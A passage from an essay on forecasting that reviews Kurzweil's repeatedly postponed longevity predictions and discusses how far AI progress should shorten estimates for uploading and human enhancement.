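Kurzweil's forecasts about the human body have fared much worse than his forecasts about software. In 2001 he expected medicine to reach longevity escape velocity by 2011. Luu points out that Kurzweil started from an inflated figure, putting the annual gain in life expectancy at almost half a year when it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, and he now says 2032.

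The date has slipped 21 years in a quarter of a century. Bostrom's remark about receding dates now fits longevity better than AI, and in this case the same person has been moving the same date. According to *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019*, Kurzweil also expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019, but the American figure that year was 78.9. The nanotechnology breakthroughs he expected around 2025 have not come either.

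Armstrong and Sotala's data covered only AI, so their finding about lifetimes doesn't extend to this forecast. Fuller's suspicion still applies to it, because Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 84 in 2032.

These misses count against Kurzweil's way of predicting medicine, which assumes that medicine improves like computing, but they are only weak evidence for a distant date. A forecast of a cure for ageing by 2011 would have been wrong whether the cure was coming in 2040 or 2400.

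The sceptics' failed forecasts are equally hard to apply to posthumans. Aaronson, Hanson and Hofstadter all underestimated computers, but none has had to retract anything about brains or bodies. Marcus expects brain-computer interfaces to improve greatly, but thinks they could take "many decades or even centuries" to do what Kurzweil wants. Pearce now hopes for earlier dates because he thinks AI could contribute more than he had expected, not because of any success in changing people.

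How much the record on AI should change a forecast for altered humans depends on why the forecast set a distant date. Suppose someone in 2012 thought that human-level AI and uploading were both 300 years away. They now have good reason to think the first estimate was far too long. If they chose 300 years for uploading because brains are hard to understand, they should shorten that estimate too, since machines that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may also be able to help with neuroscience. If they were thinking of the years people would need to slice, scan and test brain tissue, a proof in number theory gives them very little reason to change the uploading estimate.
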